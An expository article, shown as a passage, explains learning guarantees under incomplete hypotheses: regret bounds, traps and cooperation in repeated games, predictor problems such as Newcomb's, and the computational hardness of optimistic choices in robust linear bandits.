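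Of the three algorithms, only the one by Tian and colleagues is computationally efficient. It stores about one value for each step and state, plus a score for each action there, and updates them with simple arithmetic. Appel and Kosoy don't address computing time, and their method requires minimizing over policies and hypotheses in every episode. The algorithm by Liu and colleagues keeps a weight for every candidate table, and there are about 10²⁵⁴ tables in the example with a million episodes. Both √T results therefore show that the data contain enough information for fast learning, but neither provides a practical algorithm.

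### Why inequalities don't slow learning here

The rate is better here than for learning from reward lower bounds in a high-dimensional cube because, with finitely many states and actions, a better reward could be hidden in at most HSA places. In the cube, the number of such places grows without limit as the learner looks for smaller improvements.

A game with 20 steps, two states and two actions has about a trillion deterministic policies but only 80 combinations of step, state and action. If a model overestimates the reward of its recommended policy, at least one of the model's inequalities must be false at some step and state that the policy reaches. The learner can therefore test the inequalities separately.

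The result stops being useful when there are many states, because the bound grows with S^(3/2). If 20 yes-or-no features describe a state, there are about a million states. With five steps and four actions, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on average regret takes about 10 million episodes to fall to 0.1 with ten states and about 10²² with a million. Continuous states would require a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as it does for continuous arms. In such environments, a learner needs hypotheses that connect the rewards in different states, so that it can use experience in one state to learn about others.

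## Guarantees for whole policies: irreversible mistakes, predictors and other learners

When an environment restarts after every episode, a bad experiment spoils at most one episode. Many environments never restart, and some contain other agents who remember what the learner did. In 2017, Kosoy suggested using incomplete hypotheses of the form "if you follow policy p, you will get at least v" for such environments. Each hypothesis leaves open what happens under other policies. A learner that finds out which of these hypotheses are true can eventually do at least as well as the best policy they cover.

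Kosoy hoped that several such learners would reach something like a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The equilibrium would not be exact, because each learner would only match the simple policies in its hypotheses, and a more complicated policy might do better.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In each round of this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The learner's rewards are:

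| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Learner defects | 5 | 1 |

A learner that knows only these rules can guarantee itself 1 per round, by always defecting.

Suppose the other player uses tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move. The hypothesis "play tit-for-tat from the start and average at least 3" is then true, because two tit-for-tat players always cooperate. No policy has a better long-run average against this player. Constant defection averages about 1, and alternating between cooperation and defection averages 2.5.

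A learner can experiment here without losing much. Suppose it also has the hypothesis "the other player always cooperates", under which defecting would give 5 per round. An optimistic learner tries defecting first. It gets 5, then 1 when the other player copies its defection, which refutes the hypothesis. It then cooperates, getting 0 in the third round and 3 in every round after that. It gets 6 in the first three rounds instead of 9, so its regret is 3 however long the game lasts.

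To restore mutual cooperation, the learner has to cooperate twice in a row. If it started tit-for-tat in round 3, then in round 4 it would copy the other player's defection, and the two would take turns defecting.

Now suppose the other player cooperates until the learner's first defection and then defects forever. Playing tit-for-tat from the start still guarantees 3 per round. But if the learner begins with the same experiment, it gets 5, 1, 0 and 0 in the first four rounds. By then it can no longer use the guarantee. It knows that cooperating doesn't help, and the most it can get is 1 per round, by defecting. After 1,000 rounds it has 1,002 instead of 3,000.

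### Traps

Learning theorists call an action with irrevocable consequences a trap. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates traps with two environments and two possible first moves. In one environment, move A leads to the best outcome in every later round and move B leads to the worst, and in the other environment the effects are reversed.

Suppose the two outcomes pay 1 and 0 per round, and the learner chooses A with probability q. The learner finds out which environment it is in only when it can no longer use that information, so its expected regret over T rounds is (1 − q)T in the environment where A is right and qT in the other. These add up to T, which means the expected regret is at least T/2 in one of them.

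This problem remains with incomplete hypotheses. An exact description is a special case of an incomplete hypothesis, so a class that contains both environments is still impossible to learn. A quasi-Bayesian agent would use a prior to choose which move to risk, but that wouldn't guarantee low regret.

Other agents can create traps even when they are willing to cooperate. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) describes a partner who wants to coordinate on one of two actions. If the learner chooses that action from the start, it gets 2 per round. If it ever chooses the other one, the partner switches permanently to a safe action that gives the learner 1 per round. A learner that doesn't know which action the partner prefers can do no better than toss a coin at the start, which gives an average of 1.5 per round. Loftin and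 Oliehoek concede that such an unforgiving partner may seem unrealistic, but find it plausible that an agent would switch to a safe strategy when its partner doesn't behave as expected.

### Assumptions that make learning possible

Episodes are the simplest remedy, since they undo every mistake. For learning without episodes, *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, an essay that develops an idea of Kosoy's, assumes that every hypothesis is resettable. This means that the hypothesis has finitely many states, and from any of them the learner has a policy that leads back to the initial one. The tit-for-tat hypothesis is resettable because a single cooperative move returns it to its initial state.

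The essay's learner uses optimistic fitting. Its hypotheses contain no probabilities, so a single contradictory observation is enough to reject one. If the list of hypotheses is finite, the learner's long-run average reward is at least the guaranteed value of every true hypothesis on it.

The proof limits how much reward the learner can lose by following each false hypothesis. While the learner follows one, everything it sees still fits that hypothesis. Whenever the history returns to an earlier state of the hypothesis, the average reward over the rounds in between must be about the guaranteed average or more. Otherwise the same loop could repeat forever and keep the learner below the guarantee. Only the rounds outside such loops can fall well short, and there are at most as many of these as the hypothesis has states.

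A similar result holds for hypotheses with probabilities. According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Kosoy proved that a class of hypotheses with finitely many states is learnable if the learner can get from any state to any other, whatever nature does.

These assumptions weaken the guarantee when the environment contains a trap. The hypothesis "the other player cooperates as long as I have never defected" is true of the unforgiving player, but it isn't resettable. A resettable hypothesis that is true of this player must allow permanent defection even from its initial state, so it can't guarantee more than 1 per round. If the class contains only such hypotheses, the learner that defected in the first round has no regret, even though it lost the chance to earn 3 per round.

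Being able to recover eventually is also not enough. A partner might use fictitious play, a simple learning rule that chooses the best reply to the frequencies of the learner's past actions. If the learner has chosen one action a million times, it may have to choose another a million times before the partner changes its reply. The long-run reward from each action is the same whatever the learner did before, and Loftin and Oliehoek call partners with this property "open-ended". But there is no limit on how long the learner may have to wait to see that reward.

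They proved that no algorithm has low regret against all open-ended partners. Suppose each player has N actions, and they get 1 if they choose the same one and 0 otherwise. For any algorithm, there is an open-ended partner against whom it loses nearly

½·((N − 2)/N)²

per round or more, compared with the best fixed action. With ten actions, that is 0.32. The partner keeps extending the time for which the learner must stick to one action before its long-run reward becomes visible. Loftin and Oliehoek point out that earlier algorithms do succeed if this time is limited. In a resettable hypothesis without probabilities, the number of states sets such a limit.

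### When the other player is also learning

A Bayesian player can learn to predict another player if its prior gives positive probability to that player's strategy. Game theorists say that such a prior contains a grain of truth. Priors like this are hard to construct when both players are learning because, as Kosoy and Pathak point out, a good strategy against opponents from some class may fall outside that class. If Alice and Bob each expect the other to use a strategy from the same class, but Bob needs one from outside it to play well, Alice faces a strategy she has not considered.

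*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) studies players who choose optimally given beliefs that satisfy a diversity condition. In many repeated games, each player chooses a strategy that the other was certain would not occur.

Small classes can avoid this. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a prisoner's dilemma example by Kalai and Lehrer, who introduced the problem in 1993. Each strategy in the class either cooperates forever or starts defecting at some fixed round, but if the other player defects first, it defects permanently. Whatever a player believes about when the other will stop cooperating, some strategy in the class is a best reply. For example, a player who expects the other to stop in round 50 may do best to stop in round 49. However, the class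 excludes even simple strategies such as tit-for-tat.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses a reflective oracle to construct a much larger class. The oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program consults the same oracle. A program could ask which of two outputs it is more likely to produce and then produce the other. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random, which gives each output probability ½.

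With this device, the class contains all computable strategies as well as the best Bayesian replies to beliefs about the class. Wyeth and colleagues show that a computer can approximate a suitable oracle, though it can't determine how close the approximation is at any stage. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* objects that there are a huge number of such oracles and that all the players have to use the same one. Wyeth and colleagues describe the problem as solved, but Kosoy and Pathak, who are looking for a general and natural class, consider it open.

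Incomplete hypotheses ease the problem because Alice no longer needs a full description of Bob. The hypothesis "Bob cooperates whenever I cooperated in the previous round" can be true even if Bob's program is too complex for her to represent. *fixed points in mortal population games* compares such beliefs to Newton's laws, which predict the path of a falling object but not tomorrow's weather.

However, a valuable hypothesis about Bob may be false. If both players always defect, each gets 1, which is all the rules guarantee. Neither has regret unless its hypothesis class contains a true hypothesis that guarantees more. Kosoy finds this result disappointing because a player can achieve it by learning the rules of the game and nothing about the other player.

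*Infra-Bayesian haggling* argues informally that two optimistic learners would often do better. Both begin by defecting in the hope that the other will cooperate. When this fails, they turn to less ambitious hypotheses, until their demands are compatible. Some of these hypotheses work like passwords. They predict that after the learner makes a particular sequence of moves, the other player will cooperate as long as the learner does. If both players complete their passwords at the same time, each sees what it expected, and they continue to cooperate.

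The essay conjectures that two players will usually end up close to a Pareto-optimal outcome, where neither player could do better without another doing worse. Alternatively, one player may settle for the most it can secure by itself while the other makes the best reply. The essay also gives a three-player example where the bargaining stops at an outcome that is not Pareto-optimal. Kosoy, who supervised the work, wrote in a review that "there is not even a rigorous conjecture at present".

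### Predictors

An agent that predicts the learner's actions is also hard to model exactly. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the closed box holds $10 only if the predictor expects the learner to leave the $1 in the open box. Kosoy turns the problem into a zero-sum game between the learner and nature, which makes a hidden guess in place of the predictor. If the learner's action proves the guess wrong, the learner receives a very large imaginary reward.

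| | Nature guesses "closed box only" | Nature guesses "both boxes" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $10 | very large | $10 |
| Take both boxes | very large | $1 | $1 |

Nature therefore always guesses correctly, so the learner does best by leaving the dollar and taking only the closed box, just as it would if its choice controlled the box's contents. If wrong predictions had their real payoffs, taking both boxes would have the better worst case, because taking only the closed box could pay nothing.

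If the game repeats and the predictor is always right, this hypothesis is true. A learner with low regret then gets close to the game's maximin value, which is the most it can guarantee with a definite choice. Here that is $10 per round. Kosoy notes that almost any reasonable learning algorithm would also learn to leave the dollar, because it would keep finding the closed box full when it left the dollar.

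A problem called counterfactual mugging is more demanding. In each round, a fair coin decides whether the predictor asks the learner to pay 0.1 or may instead give it a prize of 1. The learner gets the prize only if the predictor expects that it would have paid if asked. According to Kosoy, ordinary reinforcement learning fails here. Paying only ever reduces the reward in the rounds where the learner does it. In her version, a wrong guess by nature gives the learner 2 when its answer exposes the mistake. The expected rewards per round are:

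- if the learner pays, ½·1 − ½·0.1 = 0.45 for a correct guess and ½·(2 − 0.1) = 0.95 for a wrong one;
- if the learner refuses, 0 for a correct guess and ½·1 + ½·2 = 1.5 for a wrong one.

Paying guarantees 0.45 and refusing guarantees nothing, so the learner should pay.

The construction assumes that the learner can't randomize against the predictor. If it could toss a hidden coin, any guess would be wrong half the time, and the learner's best policy under the model would be to randomize and collect imaginary rewards that no real predictor gives. For predictors that forecast probabilities, Kosoy sketched a different family of hypotheses, each of which limits how much a gambler can win by betting against the forecasts. In their test of Newcomb's problem, Aryal and colleagues instead let the predictor read the learner's probabilities directly, so their model needs no imaginary reward.

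In the replies to Kosoy's proposal, one commenter objected that Newcomb's problem already specifies what the learner gets after a wrong prediction, so changing that reward might formalize the wrong problem. Kosoy answered that an observer would still see the learner get the highest reward in the repeated game, whatever its internal model was. She also thinks statements about what would have happened have no meaning independent of the observer. The commenter largely accepted this but still asked why maximizing the worst case is the right rule. Another commenter pointed out that an imperfect predictor does make mistakes, so the learner may observe the true reward for them. Kosoy suggested modeling such a predictor as a perfect one with random noise added.

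The answer about the repeated game is convincing when the learner's actions can expose a wrong guess, but in some problems they can't. Suppose the $10 box is transparent, and the predictor fills it only if it expects the learner to leave the dollar on seeing the box full. Nature can guess that the learner would take both, and so leave the box empty in every round. The learner then never sees a full box and can't prove the guess wrong, so no policy guarantees more than $1. Kosoy acknowledges this limitation. The construction works again if noise sometimes fills the box regardless of the guess, because the learner can then show what it does when the box is full.

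## Computing the optimistic choice

The theorems for linear robust bandits and for environments with states limit how much experience a learner needs, but not how long the learner takes to compute its next action. A learning problem can require little experience but an infeasible amount of computation, or the reverse. For example, a single observation of the product of two 300-digit primes is enough to determine both primes, but no known method for ordinary computers can recover them in a feasible time.

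Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Here the size includes the number of rounds, the length of the problem's description, and 1/S, where S is the smallest "sine" the hypotheses may have. IUCB, Kosoy's algorithm for linear robust bandits, has regret of order √T but no such limit on its computing time. In a November 2026 post on the paper by Kosoy and Pathak, Pathak writes that aligning very capable AI will require learning algorithms with proofs of efficiency in both regret and computing time.

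Computation can be slow even with exact hypotheses. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* proves a computational hardness result for a class of reward functions in ordinary bandits. Incomplete hypotheses add a further difficulty.

### A maximum over a minimum

If an exact hypothesis makes the expected reward a linear function of the arm, and the arms form a ball, the best arm is easy to find because it lies on the edge of the ball, in the direction in which the reward rises fastest. With an incomplete hypothesis, the learner has to find the lowest expected reward that the hypothesis allows for each arm, then choose the arm for which this is highest.

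Suppose an arm is a number x from −1 to 1, and an outcome is a point (u, s) in a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. The hypothesis is that u averages x/2, and the reward is s. The worst case is the lowest point of the disc at u = x/2, so arm x guarantees an average reward of −√(1 − x²/4). This is −1 at x = 0 and rises to about −0.87 at x = ±1.

The guaranteed value is convex in the arm whenever the equations and the reward are linear. Nature can answer an arm halfway between two others with the average of its worst replies to those two, so the halfway arm guarantees at most the average of their values. Some best arm is therefore at an extreme point of the set of arms, but a search that only moves uphill may end at the wrong extreme point. Checking all of them can be infeasible, since a cube in 100 dimensions has 2¹⁰⁰ corners.

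Nature's options also depend on the arm. Optimization researchers call this decision-dependent uncertainty, and it can make worst-case planning much harder. *The complexity landscape of robust (integer) linear programming* (Henke, 2026) classifies many such planning problems by difficulty. Some can be solved in polynomial time, but when the decision affects the uncertainty, some versions are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every instance.

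### A growing ellipsoid

Kosoy and Pathak found a family of robust bandits in which the learner can make its optimistic choice in polynomial time. The arms x form a ball, and so do the outcomes y, possibly in a different number of dimensions. The reward is linear in both. Each hypothesis says that the expected outcome satisfies equations of the form

Bx + Cy + d = 0,

where the learner doesn't know the coefficients B, C and d. A different arm shifts the line or plane of allowed outcomes but doesn't turn it.

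The learner combines the arm x and the outcome y into one vector, w = (1, x, y). Under the true hypothesis, the expected value of w lies in the same linear subspace whichever arm the learner plays. The new algorithm estimates this subspace directly, whereas IUCB eliminates hypotheses. The estimate uses an ellipsoid that starts as a small ball around the origin and grows as data come in.

The simpler version divides the T rounds into blocks of n rounds. In each block, the learner does the following.

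1. If some arm has no possible outcome for which w is inside the ellipsoid, choose that arm.
2. Otherwise, find the lowest reward for each arm among the outcomes inside the ellipsoid, and choose the arm for which this is highest.
3. Play the chosen arm n times and average the outcomes.
4. If the average puts w outside the ellipsoid, stretch the ellipsoid in that direction.

The learner is optimistic because it assumes that nature will do only the kinds of things it has done before. When this assumption is right, it adds little regret. As with IUCB, the averages satisfy the true equations to within about 1/√n, so the ellipsoid stays close to the flat space, and nearly everything inside it is something nature could do. The highest score in step 2 can therefore exceed the benchmark, but it can't fall below it by more than a multiple of 1/√n. If the new average lies inside the ellipsoid, the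 learner has earned at least this score per round, and the block adds at most order √n to the regret.

If the average lies outside, the block may have cost as much as order n. But the stretch then increases the ellipsoid's volume by more than 41%. Since w has a limited length, this can happen only about log n times, multiplied by the number of coordinates of w. Adding the two kinds of block gives a regret of order

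n·log n + (T/n)·√n.

The best block length is about T^(2/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, this means 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds.

### Stopping a block early

Fixed blocks are wasteful because the learner has to finish a block even if the first ten outcomes show that it chose the wrong arm. To avoid this, the improved version measures how unfamiliar an outcome is:

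p(x, y) = wᵀV⁻¹w,

where the matrix V describes the ellipsoid. The value is at most 1 inside the ellipsoid and grows with distance outside it. The score of an arm is now

the minimum over all outcomes y of r(x, y) + λ·p(x, y).

The imagined opponent may pick any outcome in the ball but incurs a penalty for unfamiliar ones. The learner plays the arm with the highest score. After every round, it recalculates p for the average outcome, and it ends the block once p times the number of rounds in the block reaches 1. It then stretches the ellipsoid, giving longer blocks more weight.

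Blocks are therefore short when the outcomes are surprising. If the average differs by 0.5 from anything the learner has seen, in a direction for which it has no data, the block ends after at most 4 rounds. If the difference is only 0.01, the block may last 10,000 rounds, but each round does much less harm.

The stopping rule limits the penalty part of the regret to 4λ per block, however long the block is. The rest of the regret is of order 1/λ per round. As before, the number of blocks grows like log T, so the total is of order λ·log T + T/λ. With λ = √T, regret grows like √T up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate.

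The constants are still large. Suppose arms and outcomes each have ten dimensions, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and S has its best value, 1. With λ = √T, the explicit bound falls below the trivial limit of 2T only after more than 200 trillion rounds. Tuning λ to this problem would reduce that to about 50 billion rounds. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but Kosoy and Pathak report no experiments.

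Kosoy and Pathak's paper is a preprint from October 2026, and the November post about it had no comments checking its proofs. They write that they proved the T^(2/3) bound and the hardness results mostly themselves, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used their notes to improve the rate to √T. AI models also drafted the proofs in the appendix over many rounds of feedback. The argument for the faster rate is short enough for a specialist to check by hand.

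### Turning the minimum into a maximum

The learner still has to find the arm with the highest score, and each score is a minimum. Convex duality rewrites this minimum as a maximum.

The method relies on the fact that, for any number w, w² is the maximum of zw − z²/4 over all z. If w = 3, the maximum is 9, reached at z = 6, while z = 4 and z = 8 both give 8. The penalty λ·p is a square of this kind in several dimensions, so it is also a maximum over an auxiliary vector z.

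The score is now a minimum over outcomes of a maximum over z. By Sion's minimax theorem, swapping the minimum and maximum here does not change the value. For a fixed z, the expression is linear in y, so the minimizing outcome is on the edge of the ball, directly opposite the coefficient vector, and the minimum is minus that vector's length.

Write the reward as a·x + b·y, and split z into parts z₀, z_X and z_D that match the parts 1, x and y of w. The highest score of any arm is then the maximum, over x and z together, of

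a·x + z₀ + z_X·x − |b + z_D| − zᵀVz/(4λ).

The learner now has a single maximization problem instead of a maximum over a minimum. The problem is still not convex, because z_X·x multiplies two unknowns, and such products can create local maxima that are not global. However, Daniel Bienstock proved in 2016 that a computer can solve quadratic problems of this kind to any required accuracy in polynomial time if the number of quadratic constraints is fixed and one of them confines the variables to a bounded ellipsoid. The single inequality |x|² ≤ 1 describes a ball in any number of dimensions, so the whole problem needs only six constraints. With a cube, the number of constraints would grow with the dimension.

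Bienstock's method gives an approximate answer, but its running time grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. An error of 1/T in each score adds at most 1 to the total regret. The learner needs to solve the problem only once per block, which in the ten-dimensional example is at most about 360 times in a million rounds.

### Why hard planning makes learning hard

Kosoy and Pathak also show that small changes to this family make the problem NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

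Most of their proofs concern planning, which means finding the best arm when the true hypothesis is known. A learner faces this problem too, even though it never has to state which arm is best, because anyone with a fast learner could use it to plan. The planner runs the learner in a simulation and responds to each arm the learner chooses with the worst outcome the known hypothesis allows. If the learner has low regret, most of the arms it chooses must have nearly the highest guarantee, so the planner can use the arm from a random round.

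For example, suppose the learner's regret is at most 100·√T. Over 9 million simulated rounds, the chosen arms fall short of the best guarantee by an average of at most about 0.033. One of these arms picked at random is then within 0.1 of the best guarantee with probability at least two thirds. Therefore, if planning is hard, fast learning is also hard, provided that nature's worst replies are easy to compute, as they are in these proofs.

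### Small changes that make the problem hard

| Arms | Outcomes | Equations | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Bx + Cy + d = 0 | polynomial time |
| Simplex | Ball | Bx + Cy + d = 0 | polynomial time |
| Ball | Simplex | Bx + Cy + d = 0 | NP-hard |
| Polytope | Ball | Bx + Cy + d = 0 | NP-hard |
| Ball | Ball | C may vary with the arm | NP-hard |

A simplex is a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in more dimensions, and a polytope is any bounded shape with flat sides. If the arms form a simplex, the learner can treat each corner as a separate arm and use an ordinary adversarial-bandit algorithm, because a simplex has few corners.

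The case where the outcomes form a simplex matters more, because it covers every problem with finitely many outcomes. The proof uses pairs of outcomes, where each outcome gives a reward of 1. The hypothesis fixes only the difference between the two probabilities in each pair. If the difference is t, the smallest possible sum of the two probabilities is |t|, so the guaranteed reward is the sum of |t| over all pairs. The learner therefore wants every difference to be far from zero, in either direction, but it can't set them independently because they all depend on its choice of arm.

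Choosing the directions amounts to solving MAX-CUT, an NP-hard problem. The task is to divide a network's points into two groups with as many connections as possible between the groups. Here, each point represents a pair of outcomes, and the sign of the pair's difference determines the point's group.

For polytopes, the proof uses a cube of arms and a version of the disc example in which each coordinate of the arm represents a point in a network. The guarantee rises with the sum of (x_i − x_j)² over all connected pairs of points i and j. This sum is largest at a corner of the cube, where every coordinate is 1 or −1. With three points that are all connected, the corner (1, 1, −1) gives 0 + 4 + 4 = 8, which is four times the number of connections between points with coordinate 1 and points with coordinate −1. The corners make the problem hard, since maximizing the same sum over a ball is routine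 linear algebra.

The last change in the table lets the arm turn the plane of allowed outcomes as well as shift it. In the example that proves hardness, each arm allows exactly one expected outcome. Nature therefore has no influence on the expected reward, and the difficulty comes entirely from how the equations depend on the arm. They multiply the arm's coordinates together so that the reward contains products of three coordinates, and finding the best arm then gives the size of the largest clique in a network (a group of points that are all connected to each other). Kosoy's 2025 theory allows such equations, so no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve low regret on every problem the theory covers, unless all NP problems have fast, possibly randomized, solutions.

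These worst-case results rule out a single fast method that works for every problem in a family, but many of those problems may still be easy. For example, if the outcomes of a three-outcome robust bandit form a triangle, that doesn't by itself make the bandit hard.

### When planning is easy but learning is hard

A fast planner doesn't guarantee a fast learner either. Kosoy and Pathak prove this with an example that amounts to choosing groups of k people out of n. Each hypothesis specifies one group whose members all know each other, but leaves open which other pairs do. The reward is the share of pairs in the learner's chosen group who know each other. Planning with a known hypothesis is trivial, because choosing the specified group guarantees the full reward of 1.

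Suppose nature shows the learner the same complete list of acquaintances after every round. The learner then has all the information it will ever get after the first round. But to earn the full reward, it has to find a group in which everyone knows everyone else, which is again the clique problem. With 100 people and groups of ten, there are about 17 trillion possible groups. In any group that isn't a clique, at least one of the 45 pairs don't know each other, so the learner loses at least 1/45 per round until it finds a clique. A polynomial-time learner with low regret would therefore be a fast method for finding cliques.

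This example lies outside the family with balls and linear rewards, since its reward multiplies arm and outcome coordinates. The example shows that a subroutine that plans for any given hypothesis is not enough to make learning fast in general. Kosoy and Pathak leave open which further subroutines would be enough, and whether their methods can speed up the algorithm for environments with states.
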